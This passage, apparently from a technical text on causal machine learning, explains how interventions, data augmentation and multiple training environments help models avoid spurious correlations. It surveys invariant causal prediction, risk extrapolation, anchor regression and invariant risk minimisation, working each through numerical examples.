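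An agent that acts in its environment can collect interventional data, but random actions may rarely reach the situations that matter. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, compare this to someone who predicts sunrise from a rooster's crowing and would have to move far away to discover the mistake. In their formal version, an agent must take n particular actions in a row to reach the place where the spurious feature fails, and a random agent does this with a probability of roughly 1/2ⁿ. The reliable feature is noisy and fails with probability p. If n is 20 and p is 1%, the spurious feature fails about once in a million attempts and the reliable one once in a hundred, so a linear model gets a lower loss by relying on the spurious feature.

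Volodin and colleagues reward an agent for actions that test the associations in its current model. In a small grid world, data from these actions produced more accurate causal models than data from random actions.

### Data augmentation as a simulated intervention

For photographs, the relevant experiment would be to place cows and camels in random landscapes. An easier substitute is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples, such as rotated or recoloured images. Engineers normally use it to prevent overfitting, but Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) argue in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* that it can also simulate interventional data.

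They give a condition for when this works. Let f be the process that turns a background b and an animal's shape s into a photograph. An augmentation simulates an intervention on the background if

aug(f(b, s)) = f(b′, s)

where b′ is the background after the intervention. Altering the finished photograph must have the same result as changing the scenery before taking it, with the animal left alone.

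In a test with synthetic data, five features depended on the environment and five on the label. Augmenting the data with strong noise on all five environment-dependent features let a linear regression match one that used only the label-dependent features. The regression also beat ordinary ERM with noise on at least three of the environment-dependent features, in some cases even when the noise damaged some of the label-dependent ones.

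Augmentation can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on which augmentations are used. Ilse and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits at three angles and tested them on a fourth. Random rotations raised average accuracy from 85.7% with ordinary ERM to 95.9%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they held out one style for testing, and random colour changes raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 74.9%. But when they applied all ten augmentations at once, accuracy fell to 70.5% on the digits and 58.8% on PACS, both below ordinary ERM. They suggest that some combinations destroy features that depend on the label. For example, a dog is usually upright, so random rotation removes a useful clue.

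They chose augmentations by training a classifier to identify the environment and keeping those that most reduced its accuracy. This method needs environment labels and a sensible list of candidates, because blanking out the whole image would hide the environment completely but also remove the features of the label. They acknowledge that real applications usually offer no way to check that an augmentation changes all of the environment's features and none of the label's. Rotating digits, their own successful example, meets this condition only approximately, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

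Akbar and colleagues prove that, in a linear Gaussian model with unlimited data, training on augmented data gives a causal error no higher than ordinary ERM does if the augmentation never changes the true causal function's output. The error is lower if and only if the augmentation alters spurious features.

In the river example, adding noise with variance s² to the gauge readings changes their weight to 10/(11 + s²). The weight is 0.5 if s² is 9, and 0.09 if s² is 99. But anyone who knows that the gauge does not affect the river could delete the gauge column instead. Augmentation is more useful for photographs, because they have no separate background column to delete.

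In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) used an image generator to make larger changes. Certain adjustments to the generator's internal values change the viewpoint or the background in much the same way for every category of object. Mao and colleagues applied these adjustments at random, independently of the category. Without them, the generated images would reproduce the correlations in the generator's training data. They then trained classifiers on the adjusted images together with the originals. One classifier reached 39.3% accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, which was more than nine points above the benchmark's published result.

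They also offer a guarantee for imperfect interventions, based on the bounds

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

and prove that better-chosen interventions tighten them. For photographs this guarantee is weak. Any particular image x has a probability close to zero, so the bounds run from about 0 to about 1. The accuracy on ObjectNet is better evidence for the method.

In each case, the causal knowledge comes from the person who chooses the augmentation. Engineers recolour animals to remove a spurious feature because they already know that colour does not make an animal a cow. The same recolouring would ruin a classifier that has to distinguish ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and an engineer cannot tell from the training loss which situation they are in.

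### Recovering a causal model from an agent's decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from an agent that already handles interventions and ask what it must have learned, whereas the argument so far has started from the data. They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best achievable one.

Their theorem makes these assumptions:

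- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as a forecast does not change the weather. This covers classification and regression.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of those variables.
- The agent has low regret under every "local" intervention, which sets or transforms a variable without consulting the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions. They include interventions on variables that the agent cannot observe.
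- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.

If the regret is zero, the agent's decisions under all these interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of everything that influences the payoff. This holds for all decision problems except a set of measure zero. If the regret is small, the decisions determine an approximate model. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak arrows.

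The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent forecasts whether someone's mood is good or bad, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It observes neither exercise nor mood. A researcher wants to know the probability of a good mood if everyone exercises. The true value is 0.8. The researcher announces a mixture of two interventions. The first, with probability q, makes everyone exercise. The second, with probability 1 − q, makes everyone exercise and also forces their mood to be bad. The overall chance of a good mood is 0.8q, so an optimal agent forecasts a bad mood when q is below 0.625 and a good one when it is above. The researcher can compute the true value from this switching point alone, as 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

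The researcher repeats the procedure with nobody exercising, this time forcing a good mood in the other part of the mixture. A switch at q = 0.714 implies a probability of 0.3. Since 0.8 and 0.3 differ, exercise affects mood. The full proof works backwards through the graph in this way, using the variables already identified to measure their causes.

An agent whose regret can be as high as 0.05 may switch slightly too early or too late, so the researcher's estimate of the first probability could lie anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84.

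Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for low regret under such interventions. They conclude that learning to adapt to these shifts is equivalent to learning a causal model.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for an agent that stays in one environment but pursues many goals. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. The agent sees the state and does not randomise its actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of each P with an error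 of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is 0.068.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. The researcher lets the agent choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times in its next 100 presses, and the agent's first action shows its choice. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards, so the researcher can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.7. If the agent can pursue only goals about the very next state, its choices give no information about these probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

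Later work relaxes several of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes a performance guarantee on average across goals instead of one for every goal. In an earlier experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that their method still worked on agents that failed completely at some goals.

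The model in these results gives the consequences of the agent's actions, which are interventions. It is less complete than a causal graph because it does not generally determine how variables within the same state affect each other. If a state includes both exercise and mood, the transition probabilities are usually compatible with an arrow in either direction between them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* adds that questions about what would have happened otherwise cannot be answered without further assumptions.

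### Why these theorems do not rescue ERM

The theorems show that successful agents have learned a model, but not that minimising a training loss produces such agents. The predictor that ERM learns in the river example fails badly when someone fixes the gauge at an extreme value, so it does not meet the theorems' condition of low regret under every intervention.

Sometimes no training method could meet that condition. For example, a learner with only the survey of exercise and mood cannot tell what to forecast after an intervention on exercise. Richens and Everitt also conclude that rewarding an agent for performance across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent still cannot learn one that its training data do not identify.

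Both proofs reconstruct a model from the agent's decisions in many hypothetical situations. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, this shows that the agent has learned the model in the sense that its policy encodes it, not that the agent uses it to plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the proofs also rely on telling the agent which task or environment it faces. An ordinary classifier has no input for this information, so the same method cannot be used to reconstruct a model from it.

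Even the successful experiment with 20 states depended on training the agents on sequences of randomly chosen actions, which made every action in effect a small randomised trial. An agent trained on recorded behaviour may not have this advantage, because whoever chose the actions may have been responding to something missing from the records, like the doctors who gave larger doses to sicker patients.

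## What environment labels add

Engineers who cannot run experiments often collect data from more places instead, such as more countries, cameras or hospitals. A spurious feature will fail in some of these places, but ERM may still rely on it, because ERM pools all the examples and its best predictor depends only on the distribution of the whole pool. Recording which environment each example came from makes other methods possible.

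### Why more varied data are not enough

In the shorts example, half of all days were sunny. Suppose the data come in equal parts from two towns, one sunny on 80% of days and the other on 20%. As before, people dress for the weather, and their clothes have no effect on whether they buy ice cream.

| | Sunny town | Cloudy town | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ice cream, given shorts | 0.880 | 0.683 | 0.828 |
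| Probability of ice cream, given long trousers | 0.556 | 0.284 | 0.368 |
| Probability of ice cream if someone sets everyone's clothes | 0.770 | 0.380 | 0.575 |

For a customer in shorts, the pooled predictor gives 0.828, which is too low for the sunny town and too high for the cloudy one. More customers from the same two towns would not fix this, and neither would more towns. A thousand towns ranging from no sun to constant sun, with sun on half of all days overall, give exactly the same 0.828. Including the town where the model will be used is not enough, because data from the other towns still shift the estimate towards their climates.

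*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) points out, in a remark on one of its theorems, that ERM does not in general recover the causal mechanism even if the training data include every possible intervention on the inputs. This is because ERM's solution depends on how much data come from each environment. If nearly all the data come from environments where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label, ERM will use colour.

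Giving the model the town as an extra input improves its predictions. The lowest possible log loss falls from 0.569 to 0.539 nats, and the lowest possible error rate from 28.0% to 26.1%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves that information about the environment never raises the lowest possible error, and lowers that error only if it changes some of the best classifier's decisions. Here, knowing the town changes the decision for people in long trousers in the sunny town, who make up 17% of all customers. The pooled classifier predicts that they won't buy ice cream, but 56% of them do.

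An environment label would often change nothing, because one classifier can work well in every environment. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is true of most image collections researchers use to study new environments. For example, an image of a dog should be classified as a dog whether it is a photograph or a painting.

### Inferring the environment from the inputs

A flexible network might infer the environment from its inputs. If the inputs are street photographs and shop signs differ between the towns, the signs identify the town. A town label then wouldn't improve the best predictor on the pooled photographs, which ERM approaches with enough data.

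A crowd's clothes are much stronger evidence about the town than one person's. In the sunny town 66% of people wear shorts, compared with 24% in the cloudy one, so the clothes of 20 customers are enough to identify the town about 98% of the time. Zhu and colleagues build on this idea by showing that a sample of unlabelled inputs from a new environment can stand in for a description of it. For example, a model predicting the star rating of a product review can use other texts by the same reviewer.

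This fails if the inputs look the same in every environment. For example, Zhu and colleagues mention that people disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. If two people label the same set of sentences, a pooled predictor cannot infer from a sentence which of them labelled it, so the best it can do is average their opinions.

The inference can also go wrong in a new environment. A network trained on many towns could learn how the share of people in shorts depends on the climate. If a summer camp in the cloudy town required shorts, the network would infer constant sunshine and give each camper a 90% probability of buying ice cream, instead of the correct 38%.

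Even a correct town label is not enough to identify the effect of an intervention. A predictor given the town still associates shorts with a rise from 0.556 to 0.880 in the sunny town and from 0.284 to 0.683 in the cloudy one, although the true effect is zero in both. Weather remains a confounder because it changes from day to day within each town.

A network with richer inputs might infer the day's weather, perhaps from shadows, and its predictions would then correctly ignore shorts. But someone using the network to choose an intervention must still know whether the inferred variable is a confounder or a consequence of the intervention. The loss is the same in both cases, as in the example of hypertension and the drug.

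Besides serving as an input, an environment label lets researchers compare environments. The association between shorts and ice cream differs between the towns, which suggests that shorts are not the whole explanation. Pooling the data hides this difference.

### Two rivers

The river example, in which rainfall raises the river and the river raises the gauge reading, used only one of the two environments in the original version by Arjovsky and colleagues. In the other, the variance of the rainfall and the variance of the noise in the river's level are both 20 instead of 10. The gauge works as before. These are the least-squares weights for each choice of inputs:

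| Inputs | Variance 10 | Variance 20 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.968 |
| Rainfall and gauge | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.0625 and 0.9375 |

Only the regression on rainfall alone has the same weight in both environments. ERM on the pooled data gives rainfall a weight of 0.0625 and the gauge a weight of 0.9375. The pooled predictor's expected loss is 0.918 in the first environment and 0.957 in the second, within 0.01 of the best possible loss in each, so its training loss does not reveal a problem. Changing the proportions of the two environments in the pool only moves the gauge's weight between 0.909 and 0.952.

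An engineer who has environment labels might minimise the loss in the worst training environment instead of the average loss. With any fixed weights, the loss is at least as high in the second environment as in the first, so this method fits a regression to the second environment alone and gives the gauge a weight of 0.952. The engineer could first subtract a baseline from each environment's loss, so that noisy environments do not dominate. With the variance of the river's level as the baseline, the first environment becomes the worst and the gauge's weight is 0.909.

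Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. Under some regularity conditions, a solution to the worst-environment problem is also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted average of the training losses. If no reweighting of the environments leads ERM to a model that does not use the gauge, minimising the worst loss will not either.

Worst-environment training can work if one environment breaks the spurious association. Suppose a third environment replaces the gauge reading with random noise, while the river behaves as in the first. No predictor has a loss below 10 there, and only the causal predictor achieves 10. Its loss in the first environment is also 10, so it has the lowest worst-case loss across the first and third environments. By contrast, ERM on a pool in which 10% of the rows had random gauge readings still gave the gauge a weight of about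 0.7.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues designed invariant causal prediction to find direct causes by comparing environments. The procedure has three steps.

1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the label depends on that subset in the same way in every environment. In the linear version, one set of weights must fit all the environments, and the errors must have the same distribution in each and be independent of the inputs in the subset.
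2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Report the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

The next table shows the results of applying the procedure to unlimited data from the original river and a second river that differs in one or two ways. The noise in the river's level has variance 10 in every case.

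| Subset | Rainfall variance rises to 20 | Gauge noise variance rises to 5 | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Rainfall | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gauge | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rainfall and gauge | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Reported causes | Rainfall | None | Rainfall |

When only the rainfall changes, rainfall and the gauge together pass the test, even though the gauge is not a cause. Because a passing subset can include inputs that are not causes, the procedure keeps only the inputs that all passing subsets share. When only the gauge changes, the river's level has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty subset passes and the procedure reports no causes.

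If each test rejects a true hypothesis with a probability of at most 5%, then with a probability of at least 95%, every input the method reports is a direct cause. This is because the full set of direct causes passes its test with a probability of at least 95%, and when it does, the inputs shared by all the passing subsets must belong to that set. The method may still miss some or all of the direct causes.

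The method assumes that nobody intervenes on the label or changes how it responds to its causes. The basic version also assumes that no hidden confounder links the label to those causes. The environments must not depend on the label or its effects, so sorting rivers into "high" and "low" would not be a valid way to define them. However, researchers do not need to know which variables changed between environments or assume faithfulness.

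The original pair of rivers violates these assumptions because the noise in the river's level differs between environments. Even rainfall alone fails, because its prediction errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Every other subset fails too, so the method identifies no causes. It also identifies none for the two towns if nobody records the weather, since neither shorts nor the empty subset passes. If the weather is among the inputs, weather alone and weather with shorts both pass, so a version of the method for yes-or-no labels reports only the weather, which is in both subsets.

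Peters and colleagues explain that when the method's assumptions are violated, it usually reports no causes. If a wrong subset of variables passes the invariance test instead, they prove that, under further conditions, the reported variables are still direct or indirect causes of the label, not its effects.

The number of environments the method needs depends on what changes between them. In linear Gaussian models without hidden variables, it identifies all the direct causes if each input has a separate environment where an intervention shifts that input's mean or changes its noise. Two environments are enough if the noise of every input changes between them. Merging environments keeps the guarantee and gives each test more data, but it can only shrink the set of causes the method can identify.

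In simulations covering 100 scenarios, Peters and colleagues found that the method kept its rate of false claims at or below the 5% limit they had set. Each of the other methods, including ordinary regression on the pooled data, made false claims at least 40% of the time in some scenarios. In all 100 scenarios, ordinary regression was also worse at recovering the exact set of causes.

They then tried the method on yeast, using data on the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated normal and altered yeast as two environments, and held back the deletions needed to check each prediction. The method reported eight cause–effect pairs that they could check, and six were correct. A pair counted as correct if deleting the first gene pushed the activity of the second into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. None of the four alternative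 methods had more than two correct pairs among its top eight.

This accuracy is impressive, but it covers very few claims. About 9% of all pairs, or hundreds of thousands, meet the same criterion, partly through indirect effects. When the researchers relaxed a threshold for how well the model had to fit, the method reported 21 pairs, only 9 of which were correct.

Testing every subset also takes a lot of computation, since twenty inputs have about a million subsets. For the yeast data, the researchers first narrowed the candidates to ten genes per target and then tested subsets of at most three.

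Environments can also come from observational data. Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American school pupils from a survey into two groups by distance from the nearest four-year college, and asked what causes pupils to complete a degree. Of 8,192 subsets of the recorded attributes, 1,565 passed the test for invariance across the two groups. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree had effects clearly different from zero in all 1,565.

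### Risk extrapolation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables. Krueger and colleagues wanted a method that also works for neural networks, so they compare only the losses. Their objective for m environments is

R₁ + … + R_m + β Var(R₁, …, R_m)

where Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e. With β = 0 and equal amounts of data from each environment, this is ERM. As β grows, the network must make its losses more equal, even if that means doing worse in the environments where it did best. They call this risk extrapolation.

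Another version of the method explains the name. Take two rivers that differ only in their gauges, with noise variances of 1 and 5. A predictor with weights w₁ on rainfall and w₂ on the gauge has the loss

10(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 10(w₂ − 1)² + v w₂²

where v is the variance of the gauge's noise. The loss is linear in v, so doubling the loss at v = 5 and subtracting the loss at v = 1 gives the loss at v = 9. An engineer who minimises this combination is in effect training for a gauge noisier than either of the real ones. Larger multiples extrapolate further.

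| Objective | Gauge noise variance it amounts to | Weight on rainfall | Weight on gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | 3 | 0.231 | 0.769 |
| Loss in the worst environment | 5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Twice the worst loss minus the other | 9 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| Lowest loss with equal losses required | Unlimited | 1 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues prove that in linear models, a predictor with equal losses in all environments must be the causal one if the environments include three different interventions on each input. They assume that the inputs include all the label's direct causes, that the environments differ only by interventions on the inputs, and that the label is equally predictable from its causes in every environment.

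If the last assumption fails, the method can choose the wrong feature. In the original pair of rivers, the noise in the river's level changes between environments. The first two terms of the loss then grow with that noise, so the losses are equal across environments only if both terms are zero. This requires w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 0, which means the predictor ignores rainfall and outputs the gauge reading.

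Krueger and colleagues report this problem with their own method. In simulated linear models, the mean squared error of its estimated weights was below 0.01 when the noise in the label's effects varied between environments, but it reached 19 in a model where the noise in the label itself varied. Invariant risk minimisation, which does not require equal losses, had an error of 0.10 on the same task.

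Large networks present another difficulty because they can memorise their training examples. The loss is then near zero in every environment, which leaves almost no difference between losses for the penalty to reduce. Krueger and colleagues found that the penalty had to become strong after the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise, and that the results were very sensitive to this timing.

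### Anchor regression for bounded shifts

The causal predictor is more conservative than necessary if the gauge can be wrong by only a limited amount. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed anchor regression as a compromise for such cases. It can use environment labels to determine which shifts to guard against.

An anchor is a variable that differs between examples and that none of the other variables in the model affects. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes how an environment label can serve as one. The predictor's error on each example then has two parts, the average error in that environment and the deviation from this average. Anchor regression minimises

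(mean squared deviation) + γ × (mean squared environment average)

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ penalises models whose predictions are systematically too high in some environments and too low in others.

Suppose two sites have the original river, but the gauge reads 2 units too high at one and 2 units too low at the other. The weight on the gauge is then 10/(11 + 4γ), and the weight on rainfall is 1 minus the gauge's weight.

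| γ | Weight on rainfall | Weight on gauge | Largest offset covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 0.323 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.910 | 0.090 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | Any |

Each row gives the weights with the lowest worst-case loss for offsets up to the size in the last column. If a new gauge is off by 4.5 units, the weights for γ = 5 have a loss of about 6.8, compared with 10.6 for ordinary least squares and 10 for the causal predictor.

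Choosing γ also requires forecasting how large future shifts will be, and the protection covers only shifts in directions that appear in the training environments. In the original pair of rivers, every variable averages zero in both environments, so the penalty is always zero and anchor regression gives the same answer as pooling for any γ.

*Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) explains that an anchor, unlike an instrumental variable, may affect the label or a hidden confounder directly. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the worst-case guarantee still holds in that case, but the method may no longer find the causal weights. For example, suppose that the gauges are accurate and the sites differ because a dam raises the river at one of them. A large γ then pushes the weight on the gauge towards 1. This is right for predicting the level near other dams, since the gauge registers the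 extra water and the rainfall does not, but the weights are not causal effects.

### Regression with many variables

Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, criticise invariant causal prediction as too conservative and not guaranteed to find anything. They describe recent methods that estimate the causal weights directly, including in problems with many variables.

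Fan and colleagues proposed one such method in 2024. It starts from the premise that, in every environment, the causal predictor's error averages zero whatever the values of the direct causes. The method therefore looks for a set of inputs, and one set of weights shared across environments, that leave errors uncorrelated with each chosen input within each environment. It minimises the ordinary squared loss plus a penalty for violating this condition. The squared loss keeps the method from avoiding the penalty by using no inputs.

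This requirement allows the amount of noise in the label to vary, so the method can handle the original pair of rivers, where invariant causal prediction identifies no causes and risk extrapolation selects the gauge. The pooled predictor's error has a covariance of −0.31 with the gauge reading in one environment and +0.31 in the other. These cancel when the data are pooled, so ERM does not correct them. The causal predictor's error has zero covariance with rainfall in both environments. Because the pooled predictor violates the requirement only slightly and the gauge lowers the loss a great deal, the penalty needs a large weight before the causal predictor scores better overall.

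The method is also less conservative than invariant causal prediction. If two rivers differ only in rainfall, then rainfall and the gauge together have the same weights in both. Using both inputs therefore causes no violation and gives a much lower loss than rainfall alone, so the method would choose both, whereas invariant causal prediction reports only rainfall. The method can exclude a spurious feature only if that feature's relation to the label changes between environments.

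Gu and colleagues developed two extensions in 2025. One replaces the linear model with more flexible functions, including neural networks. The other is easier to compute but requires a stronger condition on how the environments differ. NegDRO, proposed by Wang and coauthors in 2024, gives some environments negative weights, as risk extrapolation does. Fu and Jiang say NegDRO's guarantees depend on fairly strong assumptions about the interventions that separate the environments.

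Fu and Jiang replace the average with a quantile, such as the level that a river exceeds on only 5% of days. Methods based on averages can miss a cause that has little effect on the average but a large effect on the extremes. With high probability, their estimator excludes spurious variables and keeps the true causes if the environments differ enough and the effects are not too weak. The proof covers the best solution to their optimisation problem, but does not guarantee that an algorithm will find it among the many candidate sets of inputs.

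### Identifying the whole graph

The methods so far look for the causes of one label, but environments can also reveal the direction of arrows that a single distribution leaves undetermined. In the survey of exercise and mood, both directions fitted perfectly. Suppose we run a second survey in a town where exercise has variance 4 instead of 1. The regression of mood on exercise still has a weight of 0.8 and an unexplained variance of 0.36, but the weight in the regression of exercise on mood rises from 0.8 to 1.1. If we assume that the causal mechanism is the same in both towns, exercise must affect mood. Without that assumption, a model with the arrow reversed and a different mechanism in each town would fit just as well.

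Montagna and Locatello prove a far more general version, in which the mechanisms may be non-linear. The distributions from one base environment and two auxiliary ones together determine the causal graph, however many variables it has. Earlier results for models this general needed more environments as the number of variables grew, or assumed Gaussian noise.

For two variables, the argument compares how the probability density p changes across environments. Let p⁰ be the density in the base environment and p¹ and p² the densities in the auxiliary ones. For each variable, compute the ratio

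Rᵢ = ∂/∂xᵢ [log p⁰(x) − log p¹(x)] ÷ ∂/∂xᵢ [log p⁰(x) − log p²(x)]

Suppose that X₁ causes X₂. Changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes only the noise in X₂, at a rate that depends on the mechanism. The mechanism is the same in every environment, so this rate appears in both the numerator and denominator of R₂ and cancels. R₂ therefore depends only on the noise in X₂, which is independent of X₁. R₁ generally depends on the noise in both variables, so it is associated with X₂. A researcher can find the causal direction by checking which ratio is independent of the other variable.

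The theorem requires that the graph has no cycles, the data is faithful to it, there are no hidden common causes, and the noise terms can be worked out from the observed variables. The noise of every variable must also change across environments, and the two auxiliary environments must not change it in ways that make the ratios uninformative. Montagna and Locatello show that, when every noise term changes, this last condition fails only in exceptional cases in a broad class of models. They also show that researchers can detect from the data when some noise terms do not change.

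Under these conditions, the three environments also determine the mechanisms well enough to work out what would have happened otherwise. This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the conditions exclude the alternative models that the theorem relies on. The ban on hidden common causes is a serious restriction in practice. It rules out data such as the two towns' records of shorts and ice cream, unless they also include the weather. Montagna and Locatello tested their algorithm only on synthetic data, where they could ensure that the conditions held.

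## Learning invariant features from raw inputs

In the two rivers, rainfall and the gauge reading are separate columns, so a method can test every subset of them. A photograph has no column for the animal's shape, so a method has to construct that feature before it can test whether it is invariant. The same problem arises when only two columns are mixed. If an engineer records the sum and the difference of rainfall and gauge reading instead of the originals, every non-empty subset of the new columns fails the test. A regression on the sum has a weight of 0.588 in one environment and 0.594 in the other, a regression on the difference has weights of −0.909 and −0.952, and the weights of a regression on both also change between environments. The invariant feature is rainfall, which is half the total of the two new columns and predicts the river's level with a weight of 1 in both environments.

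### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this problem. They split the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Together these form an invariant predictor if the same w has the lowest possible loss on those features in every environment. For squared loss and log loss, this means that

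E[Y | Φ(X) = h]

is the same in all environments, for every feature value h that they share. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total loss:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to w having the lowest loss on the features Φ(X) in every training environment e

Here Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w.

For the two rivers, only two linear predictors satisfy the constraint. One gives rainfall a weight of 1, so its only error is the noise in the river's level, and its total loss is 10 + 20 = 30. The other ignores both inputs and always predicts the average level, and its total loss is 20 + 40 = 60. IRM therefore selects the predictor that uses rainfall. Unlike invariant causal prediction and risk extrapolation, IRM allows the label's noise to differ between the rivers, because it compares only the label's average given the features.

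### The practical penalty, IRMv1

The constrained problem is hard to solve, because checking any representation means finding the best classifier for it in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. In their practical version, IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single number, fixed at 1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The derivative in the second term measures how multiplying all the network's outputs by a number slightly different from 1 would change the loss in environment e. If this rescaling would lower the loss in any environment, the penalty is positive.

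The penalty uses the derivative because it changes smoothly, whereas a more obvious choice, the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, jumps at exactly the solution that the method should find. This jump occurs because the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight as the representation shrinks the gauge reading towards zero. Fixing w prevents the network from shrinking Φ and enlarging w, which would push the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction.

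At ERM's weights for the two rivers, the derivative is 0.59 in the first environment, where the forecasts are slightly too large, and −0.59 in the second, where they are slightly too small. The two derivatives cancel in pooled data, but squaring each one before adding them prevents this. The table shows the weights that minimise the IRMv1 objective.

| λ | Weight on rainfall | Weight on gauge | Total loss |
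|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.063 | 0.938 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.919 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.457 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.115 | 23.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 28.5 |

The penalty shrinks the gauge's weight, but slowly as λ increases. Once the weight is small, reducing it tenfold takes roughly a thousandfold increase in λ, and no finite λ brings it to zero.

Other invariance penalties behave differently. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse a simple model in which a feature's weight is the product of two trained parameters. Some penalties remove the feature completely once λ reaches

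(a²/μ − μ) / g

where a is the strength of the feature's association with the label, μ the amount of weight decay and g the feature's sensitivity to the environment. Others only shrink the weight, as IRMv1 does with the gauge. With a penalty that removes features, some range of λ eliminates the spurious feature and keeps the stable one, provided that the stable feature has the higher threshold. An engineer cannot simply compute these thresholds from the data, because finitely many environments do not determine g without further assumptions.

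### The linear guarantee

IRM can enforce invariance only across the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem about when this implies invariance everywhere else. They assume that

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

where Z₁ contains the stable features, the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, and S is an unknown linear mixture from which a linear map can recover Z₁. The other features, Z₂, may be associated with Z₁ and ε in any way, and this association can change between environments. The data need not be Gaussian, and no causal graph is required.

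Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent directions it keeps. If at least

d − r + d/r

training environments are in "linear general position", a linear representation that gives an invariant predictor in training also gives one in every other environment that the model allows. General position means that the environments differ enough for each to rule out some candidate solutions that the others leave open. Two random halves of one data set do not qualify, because they have the same distribution. Apart from such coincidences, which have measure zero, environments do qualify.

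For the river, d is 2 and r is 1, so the theorem requires three environments, although two are enough. The number required grows quickly with the number of inputs. A representation that keeps 10 directions out of 1,000 would need 1,090 environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRMv1 with ERM and invariant causal prediction on a larger version of the river example, with ten causes and ten effects. They used three training environments with different noise levels and drew 1,000 samples. They tested eight variants, which differed in whether there was a hidden confounder, whether the inputs were mixed, and whether the changing noise was in the label or in its effects. IRMv1 estimated the weights most accurately in all eight, and its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's in most of them. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs, so it wrongly gave many causes no weight.

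The theorem would require 12 environments instead of three for a representation that keeps the ten causes. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that a few environments are enough when only the causal representation can make the label's conditional mean the same in all of them. They tried but failed to extend the theorem to non-linear representations, which photographs would need.

### How many environments IRM needs

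The theorem applies to representations that are already invariant and does not determine which one IRM will select. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) answer that question in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* for a classification problem with labels +1 and −1. The invariant features are Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the label in the same way in every environment. There are also dₑ environmental features, whose relation to the label changes between environments. The learner observes a mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from each environment.

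They prove that, when the mixture is linear, the predictor using only the invariant features is the solution to IRM if and only if there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ or fewer, some combination of environmental features looks invariant.

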